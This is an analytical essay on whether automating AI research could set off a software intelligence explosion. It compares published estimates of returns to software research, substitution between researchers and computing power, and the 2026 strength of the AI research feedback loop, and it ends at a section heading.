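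Other inputs could also move Φ across the threshold. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". With the other inputs unchanged, their shortcut formula gives a Φ of about 0.6 if the true rate of automation was half their estimate, and about 1.3 if σ is 0.5 instead of 0.3. Even at a Φ of 0.95, long-run growth is 19% a year, which most people would call an explosion. But growth takes so long to reach that rate that the difference between 0.95 and 1.05 hardly matters to a government planning for 2050.

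How fast automation spreads does matter. Davidson and colleagues' simulation and the computer-industry calibration both end in a singularity, but one takes six years and the other about forty. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* discusses models in which these weak links, the slowest tasks, set the long-run growth rate, but partial automation can still bring decades of double-digit growth first.

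A forecast of slow growth is also a weak reason to postpone safety measures. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI and hasten its dangers. Large economic gains require machines to take over nearly all essential tasks, but someone can do great harm much sooner by using AI to break a single essential part of the economy, such as the financial system.

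## Returns to software research and the threshold of one

In the economy as a whole, r is about one third, far below the threshold of 1 above which automated research would keep accelerating by itself. AI software seems to have much higher returns. Most central estimates lie between 0.8 and 2, and most of the ranges around them include 1, so a forecaster cannot yet tell from r alone whether fully automated AI research would speed up or slow down.

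Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that software progress would probably speed up once AI systems could do all the work of AI research. A company could then run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would immediately become much faster. Whether it kept speeding up after that would depend on r. They compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers, found that efficiency had probably grown faster, and inferred that r was probably above 1.

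They worried partly because many proposals for governing AI rely on computing hardware, for example by requiring safety tests for any system trained with more than a set amount of it. If software improves fast enough, dangerous systems will soon need less than that amount to train.

### Growth in efficiency divided by growth in research

Nobody has measured λ and β separately with any precision, but steady growth reveals their ratio, as it did for the whole economy:

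r = λ/β = (growth rate of software efficiency) / (growth rate of research input)

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The natural logarithms of those factors are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio is 1.07. Efficiency doubles every 9.0 months and staff every 9.7 months, and this difference of less than three weeks puts the estimate above 1.

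The ratio equals r only if progress has been steady. With β at 0.5, the same data would imply an r of 1.30 if the growth rate of efficiency was rising by 10% a year, and an r of exactly 1 if it was falling by 3% a year. No one could detect a drift that small in existing data on AI.

The estimate of r is also accurate only if people did nearly all the research. If AI systems did a growing part of it, headcount understates the growth in research input and the ratio overstates r. Tadepalli judges that AI did only a small share over the period he uses, but this gets harder to assume as companies report larger speed-ups from their own systems. λ and β must also keep their values while research input grows by orders of magnitude in a few years, and research input has never grown that fast.

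### The published estimates

The best data come from chess. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, summarises a 2024 study by its researchers Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. They studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers estimate how much playing strength each update adds. They converted those gains into equivalent extra computing time and used the number of tests run on proposed changes as the research input. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors are roughly normal, there is about a 13% chance that the true value is above 1.

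They also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. All four medians were above 1, but none significantly. For each of these they had only one average growth rate for efficiency, so they gave more weight to the chess result.

Two more sets of estimates followed in 2025. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, started with an estimate for computer vision and adjusted it by judgement. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for language models and computer vision, using the number of published papers as the research input. The table follows Tadepalli's comparison of the published figures.

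| Source | Method | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024 | Chess program, gains in strength against tests run | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Efficiency doubling times in several fields against growth in researchers | none given | 1–4 |
| Forethought, 2025 | Computer vision, with five adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models, efficiency against papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
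| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision, efficiency against papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Four measures of efficiency against staff at leading AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

These ranges were not all derived in the same way. The chess range comes from the scatter in the data, while Forethought set its bounds a factor of three either side of its best guess. Only the language-model range lies entirely above 1.

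Forethought's figure of 1.2 in the table also measures a slightly different quantity, the returns to research labour (αr) rather than r. Its model combines research labour with computing power for experiments and gives labour an exponent α of 0.5, so the underlying r is 2.4. With that computing power fixed, progress accelerates if αr is above 1.

The path to 1.2 was long:

| Step | Estimate after the step |
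|---|---|
| Efficiency in computer vision against number of researchers | 1.4 |
| Double it, because efficient training also yields more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Add gains made after the main training, such as fine-tuning | 4 |
| Reduce it, because computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Reduce it, because researchers have no new scale of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Reduce it, because software will have used up more easy ideas by 2030 | 1.2 |

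Each step has an argument behind it, but the factors are large compared with the final estimate's distance from the threshold. The doubling in the second row, for instance, is a compromise between estimates of about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Without it, the final estimate would be 0.6. Forethought also tried counting only gains in running efficiency, which avoids converting capability into numbers of researchers, and got a value between 1 and 2.

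### Why the ranges still include 1

Researchers disagree about whose work to count. Staff at the leading companies have more than doubled each year since late 2022, but those companies also use ideas from outside. Transformers, the design behind most language models, rely on residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision research. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year. Dividing his figure for efficiency by that rate would give an r of 4.4. If computing power for experiments also counts as a research input, inputs grow faster than staff and r falls to 0.80. The choice of denominator can therefore move the estimate from below one to above four.

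Efficiency is even harder to measure. Tadepalli averaged four estimates, giving half the weight to one based on the price of running open models that reach a fixed score on a science test. The table shows the value of r that each estimate would imply on its own.

| Measure of efficiency | Growth a year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models, excluding better hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
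| Computing power needed to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing power needed to train image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Gains in language models that do not depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The last estimate comes from researchers who retrained older model designs with and without individual innovations. They accounted for a gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more as training runs get larger contributed about 2,700-fold, and the remaining factor of 2.6 was independent of scale. If computing power stopped growing, as it does by definition in a software intelligence explosion, the scale-dependent part of the gain would stop growing too. Leaving this estimate out and keeping the relative weights of the others would raise Tadepalli's r from 1.07 to about 1.26.

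A 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter reviews this dispute. Published estimates of how fast training efficiency improves range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error bars. One reason is that researchers usually have to infer the trend from at most a few dozen models whose training costs they partly guess. Another is that some studies assume every laboratory has equally good software at any given date. The essayist had made that assumption himself, and reports a criticism by Whitfill that the true rate might be up to nine times slower than he estimated.

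His own best guess is a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Combined with Tadepalli's figure for staff, those rates imply an r of 2.7, with a range from 0.8 to 4.5. But the guess is for training efficiency, whereas Tadepalli needs the efficiency of running models, which determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can supply.

The essay also questions whether gains that large can come from better algorithms. Tenfold progress a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which appeared nearly six years earlier, yet the two designs are broadly similar. Better training data may explain much of the difference. Part of the gain may also come from undercounting compute, since developers often train a small model on the output of a large one and count only the compute used for the small model.

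Scale accounts for another part. In one experiment, transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design when both used 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient when both used thirty times as many. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations gives an advantage of more than 20,000-fold, but the largest experiments used about five orders of magnitude fewer operations.

Of the two corrections, faster measured progress raises r and dependence on scale lowers it. The Epoch AI essay rates an explosion less likely than its author previously did, but still gives about a 15% chance that software improves 100,000-fold in a year. Its argument may be weakest on data, because the limit from scale matters less if automated researchers can make much better training data without larger training runs.

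The estimates for different fields also measure different things, which adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI points out that its estimate for computer vision measures training efficiency and its estimate for reinforcement learning measures how much experience a system needs. The idea equation has its threshold at exactly 1 only if A is the efficiency of running AI researchers, so a value of 1.1 for either of these measures doesn't show that progress would accelerate.

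### A simulation of the years after automation

An r above 1 says nothing about how much progress would follow, or how soon. Forethought simulated this, starting from the moment when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The simulation holds computing power fixed and needs four inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
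| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to labour (αr) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel labour on the pace of progress (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Forethought based its estimate of the immediate speed-up on surveys, a simple economic model and estimates for particular tasks. Five researchers surveyed in an earlier study expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times faster. For software alone, the methods mostly gave speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. Forethought chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

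The distance to the limits is more speculative. Forethought assumed that training the first fully automated researcher would take about 10^28 operations, compared with about 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning. It allowed a gap of two to six orders of magnitude between them, then another four to ten for learning more efficiently than people do, through better data, fewer physical constraints and other improvements.

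The calculation advances one software doubling at a time. At the recent pace, a doubling takes three months, because Forethought counts a gain in capability as equivalent to extra researchers. With the median speed-up, the first doubling after automation takes about 11 days. Each later doubling takes 2^(p(1/(αr) − 1)) times as long as the one before. After every doubling, αr falls by a fixed amount, set so that αr reaches zero at the limits of software. Software progress therefore stays finite in every run, and if αr starts above one, it eventually falls below one.

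Forethought ran this model many times with inputs drawn from the ranges above. In 57% of runs, AI made at least three years' worth of progress, measured at the recent overall rate, within one year, and in 18% it made at least ten years' worth. Since Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software and half to computing power, three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

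The threshold matters much less for these results than for the long-run forecast. The next table shows how many years of AI progress take place in the first year after automation, using Forethought's procedure with p and the distance to the limits set to their medians. Software progress at its recent pace would contribute half a year.

| Returns to labour at the start | Speed-up of 2 | Speed-up of 8 | Speed-up of 32 |
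|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 |

Raising returns (r) from 0.9 to 1.1 increases the first year's progress by less than half, while going from the lowest speed-up to the highest multiplies it about fivefold. With r at 0.9 and a large speed-up, more than four years of progress fit into one year, although progress slows from the first day. Even in the central case, with r at 1.2 and a speed-up of 8, the pace peaks only a third above its starting level. Most of what a government would notice that year comes from the initial jump in pace, which doesn't require r to be above 1.

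With the median speed-up, making ten years of progress in one year requires returns of about 2.4 and limits far enough away for the acceleration to last. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a commenter questioned Forethought's upper bound for improvement beyond human learning, and Davidson reran the simulation with that bound raised from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years in one rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of fifteen years in four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%.

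Forethought also tested an obstacle that Eth and Davidson had discussed, the months it takes to train each new generation of AI. If some of the software gains go into shortening training runs, the chance of three years of AI progress in one year stays almost the same.

### Whether the numbers claim too much

One LessWrong commenter objected that the paper was more formal than its evidence justified. Much of its estimate of the initial speed-up came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess. It also gave a range of 3 to 300 times for how much better data could improve learning, without explaining why the figure could not be three million. A busy reader who saw a 40-page paper with growth equations and thousands of random draws might think that researchers had measured these quantities.

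Davidson replied that the model amounts to four lines of code and that the paper is long because it examines each input from several angles. Publishing the calculation lets other people change the inputs and see the effect. He accepted some of the criticism, removing the word "exactly" from the description of the paper's aim, adding a warning at the top about guesswork, and agreeing that the uncertainty about the limits of software was wider than the range he had used. When another commenter asked where automated researchers would find new training data, he called the treatment of data one of the model's biggest weaknesses.

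His defence of the code is persuasive, since the rerun with more distant limits showed which result depended on that guess and which did not. The objection has more force against the headline probabilities. Forethought puts the chance that progress will accelerate after the initial jump at about 60%, and that figure follows directly from the endpoints it chose. If αr is log-uniformly distributed between 0.4 and 3.6, it has a 58% chance of exceeding 1. Lowering both endpoints by 25%, a small change given the six-step estimate behind them, reduces that chance to 45%.

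### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli objects that all these estimates rely on the standard model, which adds researchers together, so that enough weak ones can replace any strong one. He points out that under this model, some number of first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

His own model divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. The tasks are weak links, with σ below 1. As technology improves, efficiency rises and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

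If efficiency improves but capability hardly does, AI completes its own tasks almost instantly, and the tasks left to humans limit the speed of research. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, unlimited computing power could raise research output at most about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do nine tenths. If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the automated workforce never grows.

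Each condition has its own version of r. Efficiency returns are the usual r, applied to the efficiency of running AI. Capability returns are how many times the ceiling imposed by the remaining human tasks doubles each time cumulative research doubles. An explosion happens only if both are above 1.

He calculates them from six inputs:

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 2.5-fold a year | 1.5 to 7.5 |
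| Growth in research staff | 2.4-fold a year | 1.9 to 3.2 |
| Growth in the length of task AI can complete | 6.9-fold a year | 4.8 to 10.6 |
| Share of that growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
| How quickly long tasks become rare (tail index) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

Efficiency returns use only the first two rows. The other four are needed because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks or a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes in half of its attempts. He combines the growth of this horizon with the spread of task lengths in METR's test set. At the baseline tail index, each doubling of the horizon automates about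 60% of the remaining human work.

The weakest step is probably the extrapolation from test tasks to real research. The tail index comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, none of which took people more than 18.5 hours, while real research includes projects that last months. Nobody has estimated σ for AI research, so Tadepalli borrowed a value from a model of the wider economy.

At the baseline, efficiency returns are 1.07 and capability returns are 3.45, so both conditions hold. Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times. The 95% intervals were 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability, and the draws divided as follows:

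| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. This finding is more robust than the 49%, because it depends on which return is smaller, not on whether either is above 1. For example, it would still hold if the growth of research staff were moderately wrong, since both returns are divided by that figure.

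### Why the share comes out near one half

Tadepalli says that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. He chose the ranges to span the published evidence, not to show how likely he thinks each value is. The data are noisy, come from past AI development and do not all cover the same period. The staff figures start in late 2022, but the prices of running models cover only April 2024 to November 2025. The model leaves out computing power for experiments. It also leaves out AI with better research judgement than any human, which could cause an explosion.

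The way the figure is calculated is also a reason to distrust it. Every draw counts as either an explosion or no explosion, so the share of draws that count as explosions measures how much of the distribution lies beyond the threshold. If the central estimate is close to the threshold relative to the width of the distribution, that share must be close to one half.

The logarithms of the draws for efficiency returns have a standard deviation of about 0.43. On that scale, the central estimate of 1.07 is only about a sixth of a standard deviation above the threshold of 1, so 56% of the draws exceed 1. Doubling the standard deviation would lower the share to 53%, and halving it would raise the share only to 62%. The central estimate would have to be about 1.7 for 90% of the draws to exceed 1.

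A share of explosions near one half can come from very different states of knowledge. An analyst who knew that r was between 0.98 and 1.02 would report about 50%, and so would one who knew only that it was between 0.2 and 5, but only the first could plan for roughly steady growth. An adviser should therefore report the range of r and the pace of progress it implies, as well as the share of explosions.

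### Which measurement would help most

Tadepalli also calculated how much learning the exact value of one input would reduce the uncertainty. He measured uncertainty by the variance of the yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), where p is the share of draws that explode. With p at 49%, the variance is almost at its maximum of 0.25.

| Input learned exactly | Share of the uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 45% |
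| Growth in research staff | 11% |
| Tail index | 2% |
| Elasticity of substitution | 2% |
| Software's share of growth in task length | 1% |
| Growth in task length | 0% |
| All inputs except growth in efficiency | 24% |

An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest growth in efficiency, but in 85% of the fastest fifth. The odds of an explosion are currently about even. Learning the rate of efficiency growth would, on average, reduce the uncertainty to about that of a forecast with odds of five to one. The remaining 31% of the uncertainty comes from interactions, because the growth in efficiency needed for an explosion depends on the other inputs.

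The table gives 0% for growth in task length because capability returns are usually well above 1 and METR's trend is fairly precise compared with the other inputs, so correcting the trend within its range would seldom change the outcome. But the sensitivity analysis covers only errors within the ranges that Tadepalli chose. The capability condition could still fail if test tasks were a poor guide to real research.

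The same limit applies to the 45%. Even a perfect record of past efficiency would only show how fast software improved while computing power was growing. The scale-dependent part of that improvement would slow or stop if computing power were fixed. To estimate the right quantity, researchers would have to hold the scale of training constant and measure how efficiency responds to research effort.

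The value of information, meaning the expected gain from learning something before deciding, also depends on the decision. A government that wants inspectors in place before three years of progress happen in one should learn more about the initial speed-up, because progress could be that fast whether r is above or below 1. Learning the growth rate of efficiency would be worth much more to a government considering Tadepalli's proposal to slow efficiency research, because at his baseline, cutting efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model.

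## Whether research labour can replace computing power

Most estimates of r count researchers as the only input to research, but testing ideas also takes computing power, which stays fixed in a software intelligence explosion. An r above 1 is enough for an explosion only if extra researchers can make up for the lack of more computing power. Whether they can depends on another knife-edge threshold, and the main estimates for AI companies fall either far above or far below it, depending on how the analyst defines an experiment.

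### A thousand times the researchers

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. With L for research labour and E for experimental computing power, research output is:

F = [γ · E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The constant γ is the weight on computing power. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes E^γ · L^(1−γ). (This σ concerns labour and experiments, whereas Tadepalli's concerns different research tasks.)

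Suppose γ is one half, both inputs start at 1, and only labour increases:

| Research output | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With 1,000 times the labour | 2.0 | 17 | 32 | 54 | 266 |
| With 1,000,000 times the labour | 2.0 | 88 | 1,000 | 7,700 | 250,000 |
| Ceiling, however much labour | 2 | 512 | none | none | none |

At σ = 0.5, a thousandfold increase in labour doubles research output, and adding more labour raises it no further. At σ = 2, the same increase raises output 266-fold. Close to the threshold, a large difference appears only with a larger increase in labour. Output at σ = 1.1 is about three times output at σ = 0.9 after a thousandfold increase, and nearly ninety times after a millionfold increase.

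### What an explosion requires

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu put this function into the idea equation in place of labour:

dA/dt = δ · F(E, L)^λ · A^(1−β)

They then suppose that AI can do all the research labour, so that L grows in proportion to software efficiency A while E stays fixed. In the notation used here, their results are:

| | Research output as A grows | Growth rate of A becomes proportional to | Condition for an explosion |
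|---|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | keeps pace with A | A^(λ−β) | r > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | grows as A^(1−γ) | A^((1−γ)λ−β) | (1−γ)r > 1 |
| σ below 1 | approaches a ceiling | A^(−β) | β < 0 |

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible because it would mean that ideas get easier to find, and a constant number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion without help from AI.

These conditions apply in the long run. Before then, progress accelerates whenever r multiplied by labour's current share exceeds 1, where labour's share is the elasticity of research output with respect to labour. The share starts at one half in the example above. As labour becomes abundant, it falls if σ is below 1 and rises if σ is above 1. With r at 2.4 and σ at 0.9, progress accelerates until the workforce has grown about 21-fold and then slows. With r at 1.5 and σ at 2, progress slows until the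 workforce has quadrupled and then accelerates without end. In the first months after automation, a government could therefore see the opposite of what the model predicts for the long run.

### Four companies and two definitions of an experiment

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and the Chinese company DeepSeek (2023–2024). They assumed that each company buys the cheapest mix of staff and computing power that will produce the research it wants. The formula then implies:

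ln(E/L) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of computing power)

If computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company should use about three times as much of it per employee when σ is 0.5, and a hundred times as much when σ is 2. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, which provided the variation needed to estimate σ.

They took headcounts from the data company PitchBook and chip prices from cloud rental rates. Wages came from the accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. They assumed that research computing power was always one third of the computing power used to train models, a ratio reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024, because no company publishes its research computing power year by year.

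The regression has two versions. One uses raw computing power as the research input, and the other uses the number of near-frontier experiments, which are trial runs comparable in size to the company's largest models. In the second version, the same chips allow fewer experiments as models grow. The table gives the estimates of σ from the main regressions and from four checks. The standard errors, in brackets, allow for guesswork in the data.

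| | Raw computing power | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different calculation of chip prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. If the errors are roughly normal, the 95% intervals for the full data run from 1.3 to 3.9 and from −0.9 to 0.7, so neither contains 1. More data of the same kind would narrow both intervals but not resolve the disagreement between them.

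The two definitions lead to opposite answers because the price of the research input falls under one and rises under the other. Raw computing power got cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as happens when one input can readily replace the other. Near-frontier experiments got more expensive because models grew faster than chip prices fell. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on them, as happens when labour cannot easily replace experiments.

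An adviser should weight the conclusions that follow from the two estimates rather than average the estimates. Someone who gives r a 60% chance of exceeding 1, thinks β is positive and finds the two definitions equally credible should put the chance of an explosion at 30%. Averaging would give a σ of about 1.2, which is above the threshold and would suggest that computing power is no obstacle, but neither regression supports a value near 1.2.

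### Weaknesses in the data

Whitfill and Wu do not say which definition is right. The data for raw computing power are better. But if the raw definition were correct, adding the size of trained models to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ. Instead, the estimate fell from 2.58 to −0.10. This is evidence against the raw definition, though both definitions could be wrong.

They describe their checks as giving qualitatively similar results, but this is not true of the raw version. When they calculate chip prices differently, its estimate falls to 0.89, which crosses the threshold that determines the conclusion. Most studies would still call the result robust because the coefficient stays positive and statistically significant.

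The assumption about research computing power is a bigger problem for the other version. Assuming that research always uses a third as much computing power as training makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the estimate of σ depends only on how headcounts moved with prices. The authors acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". Cunningham and colleagues cite later evidence that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would affect the estimate of σ only if the factor by which the ratio was wrong changed over the decade.

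The study also covers only four companies and 27 company-years, and treats all staff as interchangeable. Its method assumes that companies could freely adjust both labour and computing power. A company that cannot recruit and train people fast enough will buy chips instead, which would look like easy substitution in the data.

### Short-run data and smaller experiments

Before this study appeared, sceptics of an explosion used estimates of σ from other industries. One estimate for US manufacturing is 0.7, which would limit the speed-up of AI research to about sixfold if labour and computing power have equal weight. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues against relying on such figures, and several of its objections also apply to estimates from AI companies.

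Estimates of σ over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually find ways of working that suit whichever input has become abundant. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks, so the long-run value might apply almost at once. That is speculative, but the forecast does go well beyond the data. Studies often observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The data also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them cleverer or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best.

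Forethought thinks σ most likely lies between about 0.83 and 1, and that the choice within this range matters little early in an explosion. However, with equal weights on labour and compute, a thousand times the labour raises research output about tenfold at σ = 0.83 and 32-fold at σ = 1, so the early difference is not negligible. Forethought puts the chance of a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, on existing hardware, at 10–40%.

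A more basic objection is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If software efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and also twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs to F then double, so F doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for an explosion is again r > 1. The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* suggested other ways to use less computing power, including stopping unpromising runs early, removing subtle bugs and working at smaller scales.

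The usual reply is that only near-frontier experiments count, and better software doesn't allow more of them if companies use it to train more capable models. Forethought answers that these experiments have become much scarcer over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's stock of AI chips. If they were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is a good argument against a σ near zero if the measured progress came from better ideas, but some of it may have come from training runs getting larger.

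### Gains that appear only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports the retraining experiments behind the lowest of the four efficiency estimates that Tadepalli averaged. The revised version accounts for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain at the scale of 2023 models, about half the earlier figure. Two scale-dependent changes supply 88% of that gain, measured in logarithms. Replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer contributed a 352-fold gain, and training smaller models on more data contributed a further 3.7-fold. In small runs, all the innovations together produce less than a hundredfold gain.

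The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern transformers gets about 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs. Compared with a simpler transformer, the same series has a constant twofold advantage, because the design stays the same and only the size of the training runs grows.

Scale dependence is a separate obstacle to an explosion, because many of the algorithms that abundant AI labour found might help little until someone trained a larger model. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. If training compute is fixed, better algorithms stop increasing capability once algorithmic quality matches training compute.

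Small experiments are also less informative when an algorithm's advantage grows with scale. A laboratory limited to small runs might have underrated the transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that some valuable algorithms might look worse than existing ones at small scale. However, their study is also partial evidence that small experiments can reveal such trends. They detected the transformer's growing advantage using models with fewer than 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Researchers can sometimes see where a trend is heading by comparing several small sizes, although the study's figure for 2023 rests on a long extrapolation and the study did not test improvements in training data.

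The historical pattern may also reflect what companies wanted. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies expecting ever more chips had little reason to look for algorithms that excel in small runs. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for them, as some academic laboratories do now, but past data cannot show how many such algorithms exist.

### Experiments that could settle it

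Cunningham and colleagues consider the existing evidence on σ inconclusive and propose three ways to improve it. The most direct is for AI companies to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental computing power, then compare how much progress they make. Companies normally choose both inputs for reasons that don't appear in the data, and random allocation would remove this problem. But it would also hold back some good teams by denying them people or chips.

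A cheaper version uses AI agents instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice of both. The first two answers indicate how much each input matters, and the third shows how far progress falls short of doubling when both inputs double.

Doubling is probably too small a change for the survey to work well. With equal weights and λ at 0.6, twice the researchers would speed up progress by 19% if σ is 0.5 and by 25% if σ is 2, and few managers could estimate accurately enough to tell these apart. With a hundred times the labour, progress would be about 1.5 times as fast if σ is 0.5 and nearly eight times as fast if σ is 2. No company can hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it could run a hundred times as many AI agents on a small project. The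 version with AI labour is therefore more informative as well as cheaper, at least for research that agents can already do.

A trial at a single scale would still not show which definition of an experiment is right. Companies would have to repeat it with different targets, asking some teams for improvements that work in a small model and others for improvements that still work in a model one hundred times larger. If the computing power needed for each discovery rises in proportion to the target model's size, near-frontier experiments are the input that matters.

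## What measurements in 2026 show about an AI acceleration

An analyst may be able to detect an acceleration without knowing how far researchers can replace computing power. They would measure the whole feedback loop at once, which means estimating how much a more capable AI system speeds up the research that produces its successor. Cunningham and colleagues tried this in September 2026 with published data. They concluded that the loop was still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it was getting stronger. Their estimate is within a factor of two of the threshold, and some of its inputs are uncertain by more than that.

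### A threshold of 15% per point

The loop has three links. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, and the product of the three gives the strength of the loop. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × (elasticity of research effort to capability) × (elasticity of capability to algorithms) > 1

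In the standard model of full automation, the last two factors multiply to 1, because software that is 1% more efficient runs 1% more AI researchers. The condition then reduces to the familiar r > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They take both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to be roughly tripling each year, so r is about 1. Across past models, multiplying training compute by e, or about 2.7, goes with a gain of about 6.5 points, and they assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute. The product then exceeds 1 if one extra point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research more than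 15% more productive.

The actual figure comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16 = 0.087), which gives a loop strength of 0.56. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

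A loop of strength 0.56 still more than doubles the gain from extra research effort. Suppose a company hires enough people to make its algorithms eventually 1% better. The better algorithms add research effort, which brings a further 0.56%, then another 0.32%, and so on, totaling about 2.3%. At a strength of 0.9, the total would be 10%. An adviser who hears that the loop is below its threshold therefore cannot infer that AI adds little to the pace of AI research.

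### How firm the estimate is

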